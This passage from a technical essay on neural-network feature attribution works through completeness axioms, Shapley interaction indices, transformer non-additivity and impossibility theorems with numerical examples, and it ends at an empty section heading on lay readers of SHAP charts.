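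DeepLIFT's attributions can add up to the wrong total in networks that multiply neurons together, as many recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) its output is 1, but their formula with a zero baseline gives each input an attribution of 1, for a total of 2.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues rely on axioms because they found that no experiment could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model.

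| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the case differs from the baseline in one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score |
| Sensitivity (b) | An input that the function doesn't depend on gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores |
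| Completeness | The scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline output |
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores |

Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because if only one input differs from its baseline and unchanged inputs get zero attribution, that input must receive the whole change in output. Gradients violate sensitivity (a) even with one input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is 0. Leave-one-out scores satisfy sensitivity (a), since resetting the only input that differs restores the baseline. They fail only when inputs can substitute for one another, so excluding the zeros in the two-input network requires a stronger condition than sensitivity (a).

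DeepLIFT and relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Both networks return 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second, and both pairs are complete. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Giving them the same attributions is sensible if only the function matters, but it would be a drawback for explaining a credit refusal, where the legal question is which factors the lender actually considered.

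The axioms together do not determine a unique set of scores. Integrated Gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method based on a single path from the baseline to the input, but the Shapley value, which averages over paths that change one input at a time, also satisfies every axiom in the table. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the full output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit x₁ alone, because the minimum depends on both inputs, and they designed a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that splits the output equally. The better answer depends on whether the reader wants to know what to improve, as with the school that uses the lower mark.

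### What the fixed total leaves open

The saturated network shows that scores shouldn't all be zero when the output has changed. The success principle of Naudot and colleagues already requires this without fixing the scores' total. Completeness also fixes the total, but this doesn't reveal what each input did.

The table compares three functions at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0. The scores are the same for both inputs.

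| Function | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂), either input is sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁x₂, both inputs are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2, each input adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the product, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1/2 along the line from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same scores whether both inputs are needed or either one is enough, as the Shapley value does for AND and OR. The two methods that failed on the saturated network do distinguish all three functions.

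Shrikumar and colleagues encountered both situations in an experiment with simulated DNA. They trained a network to recognise, among other things, sequences that contained both of two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, which is an AND task. Integrated Gradients occasionally gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected this, but when a sequence had several copies of TAL1, it divided the credit among them, so each copy scored less. In another test, on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as multiplying gradients by inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation is uncommon in such data, so the practical case for completeness depends on the task.

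Completeness is also easy to achieve. Multiplying any scores aᵢ with a non-zero total A by (f(x) − f(x′))/A makes them complete, even if they are random numbers. A positive factor leaves the signs and the ranking unchanged. Rescaling would turn the leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1 for the product into 1/2 and 1/2, which would no longer show that each input was necessary.

Bach and colleagues give a similar warning about their own conservation rule. Suppose a linear model adds contributions of 3 and −1 to get 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to their absolute values gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The scores sum to 2, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

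Scores can be rescaled to satisfy completeness unless they total zero when the output has changed. Apart from setting the scale, completeness alone therefore rules out only that case, and any further constraint on individual inputs has to come from other axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that completeness and sensitivity (b) together determine every score if the model uses only one input. Adding linearity extends this result to all additive models. A later section covers a theorem on how little a reader can learn from complete and linear methods when the model has interactions.

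In some recent methods, the total is arbitrary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the components of a language model by comparing them with one another, so adding the same constant to every score does not change what the method computes. Choosing the constant that makes the scores complete would add no information about the components.

Attribution scores can also sum exactly to the output of a model other than the one being explained. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) attributes predictions to concepts through an approximation of the original network. It therefore separately measures how far the scores' total is from the approximation's output and how far it is from the original network's output. The first error can be zero even when the second is large.

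### Sensitivity to groups of inputs

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions over all the inputs. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, sensitivity-n, which holds if the attributions for every group of n inputs sum to the change in output when that group is reset to zero. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal that input's leave-one-out score, and sensitivity-n is the same as completeness when n is the total number of inputs.

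No scores can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n when inputs interact. In the saturated network, sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, but sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1. In the product, sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 1, but sensitivity-2 also requires them to sum to 1. The same argument proves the general case, because no two scores can match all three effects if removing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

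Ancona and colleagues present this as a limit for all non-linear models, but it doesn't apply to additive ones such as x₁² + x₂.

Ancona and colleagues also tested how closely different methods come to satisfying the property. For each n, they drew 100 random groups of n inputs from a case and correlated the summed attributions with the actual changes in output. Leave-one-out scores were best for identifying the few most important inputs, but they did worse as the groups grew. The researchers recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT for measuring the joint effects of larger groups. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results because the network was almost linear.

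These results help with choosing a method, but they are not evidence that the scores must add up to an exact total. Multiplying all the scores for a case by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so any advantage of Integrated Gradients in this test comes from how it divides the total among the inputs.

### Local dependence and bias terms

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each, with its own weights and bias there: f = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) ask that the scores within a region depend only on these weights and the bias, not on where in the region the input lies, a property they call weak dependence. Gradients satisfy it because they are constant within a region.

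If scores must stay the same within a region, they can't in general sum to f(x) − f(x′), because the prediction changes within that region. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of completeness, which requires only that some rule can recover the prediction from the scores and the inputs. Multiplying gradients by inputs and adding the results would count as such a rule.

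The proof counts parameters. The linear function in each region has D weights and one bias, but a saliency map has only D scores, one per input. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and no single rule can recover both functions from them. This step assumes that the scores vary continuously with the parameters, since otherwise one score could encode two numbers by alternating their digits. The conflict disappears in networks without biases.

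Srinivas and Fleuret show the effect on Integrated Gradients with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a baseline of 0, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that x₂ ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5), even though x₁ has the larger weight at both points. That ranking is a reasonable account of the change from 0, because x₂ has the larger weight along two-thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5), but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which input to change next.

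Their solution is to give the biases scores too. In a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ,

where the second sum covers all the biases. The gradients and the bias terms together form the full-gradient representation, which satisfies both completeness and weak dependence.

The saturated network can be written as a − ReLU(b − x₁ − x₂), with a = b = 1. At (1, 1), a contributes 1, while b and the inputs contribute 0. At (0.2, 0.3), below the ceiling, the inputs contribute 0.2 and 0.3, a contributes 1 and b contributes −1, for a total of 0.5. The contributions sum to the output in both cases, but both inputs still receive zero attribution at (1, 1). Completeness therefore prevents the original failure only if the full total must be attributed to the inputs. Knowing that the output equals a bias may help an engineer, but it doesn't tell a user which inputs brought the network to its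 ceiling.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret use absolute values and rescaling to combine the terms into a single heatmap, FullGrad, which therefore no longer sums to the prediction. It still outperformed Integrated Gradients in both of their tests. Removing the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output least, and removing those it ranked highest before retraining reduced accuracy most. These tests measure how well a method ranks pixels, which doesn't require an exact total.

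### Attributions built from indicator functions

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive. It proves that any complete, linear method that satisfies sensitivity (b) assigns each input the gradient times the change in that input, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is at most LdM/2 in size, where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures the method's stability.

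This is a real restriction for nearly linear models, but not for the saturated network, where gradient times input totals 0 above the ceiling and 2 below it, while complete attributions must total 1. The paper suggests extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners. However, the closer the smooth version gets to the network, the greater its curvature and the weaker the restriction. The two complete attributions for min(x₁, x₂) suggest that the axioms leave too much open when features interact.

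The paper's alternative drops completeness and starts with indicator functions, which return 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Suppose the rectangle runs from a to b for x₁ and from c to d for x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Then x₁ gets a score of d − c if it lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise, while x₂ gets b − a if it lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise. If the rectangle covers almost the whole range of x₂, whether a case falls inside depends mostly on x₁, so x₁ gets the larger score.

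A weighted sum of many small rectangles can approximate any continuous model on this range. By linearity, one can add up their attributions, and as the rectangles shrink, the scores approach

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x₂) dx.

Each input's score is the average output when that input keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its range. At (1, 1), each input scores 1 in the saturated network, 1/2 in the product and 3/4 in the plain average, so the scores distinguish all three functions. Their totals are 2, 1 and 1.5, respectively. The score of 1 also means that either input alone keeps the saturated network at its maximum.

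An input that the model ignores can still get a positive score. If f is just x₁, then x₂ gets 1/2, the model's average output. Subtracting the overall average would correct this, but the scores would then be 1/6 for the saturated network and 1/4 for both the product and the plain average, so the last two would no longer differ.

The even average is only one option in the framework. The framework allows any linear method that gives similar attributions to models with similar outputs on every input, including leave-one-out scores and Shapley values with a fixed baseline. It therefore neither requires nor forbids completeness.

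Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the similarity condition because it depends on slopes. The function sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂))/100 stays within 0.01 of zero. At (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, its Shapley values are also within 0.01 of zero, but Integrated Gradients gives +100 and −100, which sum to the correct total of zero.

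## Text models and terms for groups of words

In an invented example, a model that scores how positive a text is gives 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", −0.8 to "bad" and 0.4 to "not bad". Adding "not" to an empty text lowers the score by 0.2, and adding it to "bad" raises the score by 1.2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.1. The two values sum to 0.4, as completeness requires, but a reader can't tell from them that "not" is slightly negative by itself and raises the score only by reversing "bad".

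One compromise keeps the total but lets the pair carry part of it.

| | "not" | "bad" | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per word | 0.5 | −0.1 | | 0.4 |
| With a joint term | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The joint term is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4. The second row shows two negative words whose combination is strongly positive. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) also use negation as a motivating example in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They write that a sentiment network needs fixing if no such interaction is detectable in it, which cannot be checked with only one number per word.

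### Interaction indices

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of inputs as well as to single inputs. Long texts contain far too many groups to score them all, so most indices only score groups of up to k inputs and need a rule for handling interactions among more than k.

They all build on Δ, the quantity averaged in the interaction index for criteria. For two inputs, Δ is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, all measured with some other inputs already present. For a larger group, Δ is what the group adds beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups.

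The Shapley interaction index, also called the index for criteria, leaves the scores for single words at their Shapley values. For "not bad", it gives 0.5 to "not", −0.1 to "bad" and 1.4 to the pair. The two single-word scores already sum to the full 0.4 being attributed, so adding the pair's score raises the total to 1.8.

The terms of Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. A group of fewer than k inputs gets its dividend, which is its Δ with no other inputs present. For a group of exactly k inputs, the index averages Δ over random orderings of all the inputs. In each ordering, Δ is computed with only the inputs that come before every member of the group present.

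Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, keep the same total by extending the regression behind Kernel SHAP. They add products of switches to the explanation model:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼz′ᵢz′ⱼ + …, up to products of k switches.

They then fit g to the model's outputs with Kernel SHAP's weights. With k = 1 this gives the Shapley values.

The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg range from the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 to the full list of dividends at n = d, where d is the number of inputs. At n = 2, each pair's score is its Shapley interaction index, and each single input's score is its Shapley value minus half the score of every pair it belongs to. Here too the terms sum to the total.

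For "not bad", the last three indices all give −0.2, −0.8 and 1.4. They can differ when the model has interactions among more than k words. An example is a model that returns 1 only if three particular words are all present, when the explanation may use only single words and pairs (k = 2).

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
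| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

(Faith-Shap and the 2-Shapley values separate if the model needs four words. Each word then gets −1/5 under the first and −1/4 under the second.)

No pair of words affects this model's output on its own, yet every index gives each pair a positive score. The complete indices must divide the total of 1 among smaller groups because they have no term for the triple, the only group that should receive it. Requiring completeness from an index that stops at pairs therefore misleads readers about triples, just as requiring it from single-word scores misleads them about pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the terms for their largest groups absorb all higher interactions, and that raising k helps only by making the explanation longer.

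Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index favours the largest groups over smaller ones. In this example, the choice of index depends on what the reader wants to know. The model returns 0 for any one or two of the words. Shapley–Taylor's terms correctly predict 0 for one word but predict 1/3 for two. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one word and 1/6 for two, so it is wrong about all six incomplete texts, but its squared errors add up to 1/6, half of Shapley–Taylor's 1/3.

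Switching to a complete index does not lose the Shapley values, because dividing each joint term equally among its members recovers them. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for n-Shapley values. It also holds for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, since both satisfy group versions of the four Shapley axioms.

### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a smaller change, which keeps one score per input and adds a warning about what the score leaves out. It represents each subset of the inputs as a corner of a cube. Each edge represents adding one input, and its value is the resulting change in output. The two edges for "not" have values of −0.2 and 1.2. These would be equal if "not" made a fixed contribution.

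For each input i, the method keeps the numbers on that input's edges and sets all the others to zero. It then finds the function vᵢ on the corners whose changes along the edges best fit these numbers by least squares. The value of vᵢ at the full set is the input's Shapley value. The remaining differences on the edges are the Shapley residual, which is zero exactly when the input adds the same amount to every subset.

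For "not", the best fit misses by 0.35 on each of the four edges, so the residual has length √(4 × 0.35²) = 0.7. The residual for "bad" has the same length. With two inputs, this length is always half the size of the joint term.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The average prediction is 0.24. Learning that the light level is 320 raises it to 0.40, but if the hour is already known to be 10, the same information lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01. The light level therefore contributes +0.16 in one order and −0.24 in the other, and its Shapley value is only −0.04. A reader would probably conclude from this value that light hardly matters, but the large residual is evidence against this conclusion.

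Residuals can also be computed for groups of inputs. If the inputs to x₁ + 2x₂x₃ are independent, average zero, and all equal 1 in the case being explained, every Shapley value is 1, just as in x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃ alone. The residual for x₂ and x₃ as a group is also zero, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

The length of a residual does not identify the kind of interaction, since it is 0.5 for each input of both AND and OR. The exact calculation also requires the output for every subset of inputs, which limits it to about 20 to 30 inputs.

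### Searching for the large terms

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) subsets in total, far too many to run a model on each one. Methods for language models rely on most interactions being negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption with results in which a small fraction of interactions are large and the vast majority are close to zero.

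*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sparsity to handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with around 20 for earlier interaction methods. It masks many different sets of words and records the model's output for each. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from a noisy channel. Here the message is the list of groups that matter, so SPEX can decode it without trying every group. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, while SPEX finds the double negative.

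SPEX still needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs and groups of up to five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by dropping one member of an important group were also important. Decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

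The standard test in this work measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are masked. SPEX did up to 20 per cent better than single-input scores on long inputs, and ProxySPEX about 15 to 25 per cent better. Butler and colleagues also cite the SPEX results as showing that SHAP can have an R² below zero, meaning its scores predict worse than a constant would, even though they sum to the right total. The test puts SHAP at somewhat of a disadvantage, because random masks remove about half the words and Kernel SHAP gives the least weight to texts with about half their words removed.

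The terms from SPEX and ProxySPEX may not sum exactly to the model's prediction, because they describe an approximation that need not match the model on the full text. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the approximation error with ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, and it can run on more than 1,000 inputs. But the correction becomes noisier as the number of inputs grows, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30, so for a long text the user would still have an uncorrected approximation.

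### Why transformers are not additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2025) that interactions are unavoidable in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer combines its tokens (words or pieces of words) through attention, a weighted average whose weights sum to 1.

An attention-based model gives the same output whether its input is the word "perfect" once, twice or ten times, because attention averages identical vectors. This holds for any number of layers. In an additive model where "perfect" has a positive weight, the output would rise with every repetition. An attention-based model therefore cannot be additive unless its output is constant or depends entirely on the first token.

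The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's place in the text and could in principle reveal the text's length. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use this to undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained ordinary BERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, on data in which the log-odds were exactly the sum of the words' weights. The models' outputs still stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated.

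Complete scores can still be computed for a transformer, but the result means that they can't also predict the output for every shorter text. The proof only covers comparisons between texts of different lengths. If a method instead keeps the length fixed by replacing each missing word with a mask token, as SPEX does, a transformer that gave every token equal attention and was linear in its other layers would be additive.

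Leemann and colleagues propose a different explanation model, SLALOM, with two numbers per token: a value v and an importance s. The output is

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

Suppose "great" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0.5, and the importance scores give "great" nine times the weight of "the". The output for a text with both words is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. If the text contains only "great", the output is 2 however many times the word is repeated. In tests that removed up to ten tokens from a text, SLALOM's predictions had up to 70 per cent less squared error than those of the next best method.

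SLALOM can't represent the positive meaning of "not bad", because a weighted average of the two words' values, −0.2 and −0.8, is negative whatever the importance scores are. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. It captures only one kind of interaction, which is how words compete for attention.

### Learning a scale on which contributions add

The choice of output scale can create or remove interactions, so another approach is to search for a scale without them. *Beyond Additivity* does this with Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, a method from December 2025. It looks for an increasing function T and scores βⱼ such that, for every set of inputs A,

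T(v(A)) ≈ Σ T(βⱼ), summed over the inputs j in A,

with v measured from the baseline. It also limits how many scores may differ from zero.

If one input alone gives 3, another gives 4 and both give 5, the joint term is −2 and the Shapley values are 2 and 3. Squaring the outputs removes the interaction, because 9 + 16 = 25, and the scores become 3 and 4. Whenever the fit is exact, each score is the output its input gives alone, and T describes how the inputs combine. With high powers, the output is close to the largest single contribution, so an OR of two inputs would get scores near 1 and 1. Low powers can approximate an AND, with both scores near 0. The learned scale therefore distinguishes OR from AND, which both have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2.

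This method also fails on "not bad". An increasing T that is 0 at 0 must be negative at −0.2 and −0.8 but positive at 0.4, and two negative numbers can't sum to a positive one. The method also uses a single scale for every pair of inputs, so it would work poorly on a text in which some words reinforce each other and others repeat each other. It is meant to measure the importance of inputs to a model as a whole. In that setting, the paper finds that irrelevant or related inputs can make the right scale far from linear, even for a standard measure of accuracy such as R², and that ordinary Shapley values can then get rankings and signs badly wrong.

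### Reading a joint term

Joint terms represent interactions explicitly in the sum, but a reader can't interpret a joint term without the lower-order terms for the same inputs. If two inputs have positive single terms, a negative joint term means they partly duplicate each other, as in OR. If their single terms are zero, the same negative joint term means both inputs are needed to lower the output.

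Kang and colleagues interpret negative terms in different ways. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, they take negative interactions between parts of the dog as a sign of redundancy. In another example, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", and they suspect that the model was reproducing the familiar version of the puzzle. Both interpretations are plausible, but the minus sign alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

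With three inputs, even a positive sign is ambiguous.

| Rule | Each input | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each one is sufficient (OR) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The largest group's term is the same for both rules, so that term alone doesn't distinguish them. These terms can also be inefficient. An OR of ten words has 1,023 non-zero terms but only ten abductive explanations, each a single word. Butler and colleagues include a conversion to terms that count when any member of a group is present. The same OR then needs only one term, but the analyst has to know which kind to ask for.

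The people who build these methods acknowledge that the results are hard to read. Kang and colleagues say that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, say that the combinations of words identified by SPEX, which Yu helped to develop, remain difficult for researchers to interpret. They also question a test in which SPEX recovered the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. The markings were a flat list, so the test could confirm which sentences mattered but not how the model combined them.

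For a group of two words, the model's outputs are easier to read than any set of terms. The four scores of 0, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.4 show the reversal in "not bad" without any addition. Three words need eight outputs, which is still manageable. In a longer text, the analyst must also decide whether to include the other words when running the model, and an interaction that is strong in a short phrase may disappear in a review full of praise.

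## What a reader can infer from attribution scores

Readers of an attribution chart often want to know things it doesn't show, such as whether a higher income would have raised an applicant's credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete scores can be useless for answering such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

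### The theorem

The theorem treats the reader as running a test to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Would the output rise if this input rose slightly?" The test may use only the attributions, and its answer may be partly random. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the corresponding probability for "no".

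Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. For a complete and linear method and a moderately rich class of models, the theorem states that no test can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9, for example, has a specificity of at most 0.1, which a biased coin can match.

Three models with a single input are enough to show why. The case is x = 1 and the reference is x = 0.

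| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in every row. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises the output of f(x) = x, leaves that of min(1, 2x) unchanged and lowers that of min(2x, 3 − 2x). A test that uses only the score to decide whether the increase raises the output must return "yes" with the same probability p for all three functions. Its sensitivity is at most p, because "yes" is correct for f(x) = x, and its specificity is at most 1 − p, because "no" is correct for min(2x, 3 − 2x), so the two add up to at most 1.

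The same trick works for models with many inputs. In a sum of one-input functions, linearity lets us attribute each function separately, so replacing one of them with another that has the same score leaves all the attributions unchanged. (This also uses the fact that SHAP and Integrated Gradients give zero to inputs that a function ignores.)

The argument requires two assumptions. First, the class of models must include functions that can differ near the case and compensate elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions like those in the table are enough, and ReLU networks can compute them. Second, the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. If the baseline is a distribution, one can then adjust the function outside that neighbourhood until its average over the baseline has the required value.

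The theorem also applies to tests for spurious features that check whether a model is sensitive to an input at all. In the model min(1, 2x), the input receives a score of 1 even though small changes to it have no effect.

Scores can also mislead for much simpler functions. For f(x) = axⁿ − x, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score can have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof gives 0.286 and relies on the unstated assumption that the baseline inputs average 0.) With a = 1, n = 3 and a baseline output of 0, an input of 0.8 gets a score of 0.512 − 0.8 = −0.288. The output is lowest at about 0.58 and is already rising at 0.8, but the negative score could be read as meaning that raising the input would lower the output. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sign would mislead about 42 per cent of the time.

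*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives an example in which a feature's score is large and positive but changing the feature can't raise the output. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and its average output is 0 when x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. The output is highest at x = 1, so someone who took the score as a reason to raise x further would lower their output.

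### Experiments with trained networks

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight data sets, some tabular and some made up of images. They retrained the network ten times for each data set and explained twenty examples. They then used the attributions to infer which way to change an input and whether the model is sensitive to it.

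A test of this kind compares a score with a threshold, and each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. Together, the pairs form the ROC curve. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line. The values here describe the trained networks, not the worst case over all possible models.

The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to that diagonal. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, could do better on the tabular data, but none of them did on the images.

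They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, and they find that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. A lender can find out whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant by entering that income and running the model again. The applicant usually can't do this, which is a reason for the lender to report the result rather than leave the applicant to guess it from a chart of attribution scores.

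### Whether completeness is to blame

The theorem describes the worst case, so the scores could still be good evidence about a particular model, such as one a bank uses, if its behaviour near a case usually resembles its behaviour further away. The experiments are some evidence against this, because the scores did poorly on networks that came from ordinary training. But those experiments tested questions about changing an input. A defender of SHAP can reply that it explains a difference from an average, and that poor results on the first task don't show it fails at the second.

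The theorem does not apply to linear models. In a linear model, an input's attribution is w(x − E[X]), so a reader can infer the sign of the weight w from the sign of the score, but only if they know whether the input is above or below its baseline average. If a below-average value has a negative score, the weight is positive and a higher value would raise the prediction, whereas if an above-average value has a negative score, the weight is negative and a higher value would lower the prediction.

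Bilodeau and colleagues blame both completeness and the baseline, but the three models in the table suggest that the baseline is the main problem. If the reference is 0.9 instead of 0, the attributions become 0.1, 0 and −0.2, which are still complete and now distinguish the three models. Giving up completeness while keeping the reference at 0 would not help, because in a model with one input, leave-one-out scores also equal f(1) − f(0), so all three would again be 1.

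The better performance of gradients on tabular data doesn't settle the matter either. Unlike SHAP scores, gradients aren't complete and don't need a baseline, and either difference could explain the result. It would be useful to compare gradients with complete scores measured from a nearby reference.

Completeness also distorts the scores less in smooth models when the reference is near the input. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the joint term is 1 with a reference of (0, 0). With a reference of (0.9, 0.9), it is only 0.01 and each input's own term is 0.09, so dividing the joint term between the inputs hardly matters. Yes/no inputs have no nearby values, so AND and OR remain indistinguishable. A nearby reference also can't explain why an applicant's score is far below the average, because it only compares the applicant with a nearly identical case.

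### How specialists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), an early study of how people use these tools, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The participants used either the SHAP package or a tool for generalized additive models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that many of them did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

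The same paper cites Passi and Jackson's fieldwork at a company where managers immediately judged a model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their intuitions. It also cites two experiments. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were better at predicting the output of a transparent model with few features, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. More recently, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) described the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed.

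Data scientists seem to know that scores from different methods are on different scales. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 24 said the values aren't directly comparable. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

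The participants did not compare the values because, they noted, LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, whereas SHAP values "sum to the probability of the predicted class". This description of SHAP leaves out the baseline, so anyone who relies on it will expect the bars to add up to more than they do.

Misreadings also appear in published applied papers. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that the feature matters more than another in the world outside the model. None of these follows from an attribution without further assumptions. The second is wrong even for a linear model, unless the feature's value is one unit above its baseline.

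Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial paper that took Shapley values near zero to mean "no effect". That inference can be wrong even when the scores are exact, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for exclusive OR with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. The quotation is one example of how medical researchers have read the scores, so it is weaker evidence than a test of how clinicians generally read them.

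### What lay readers infer from a SHAP chart

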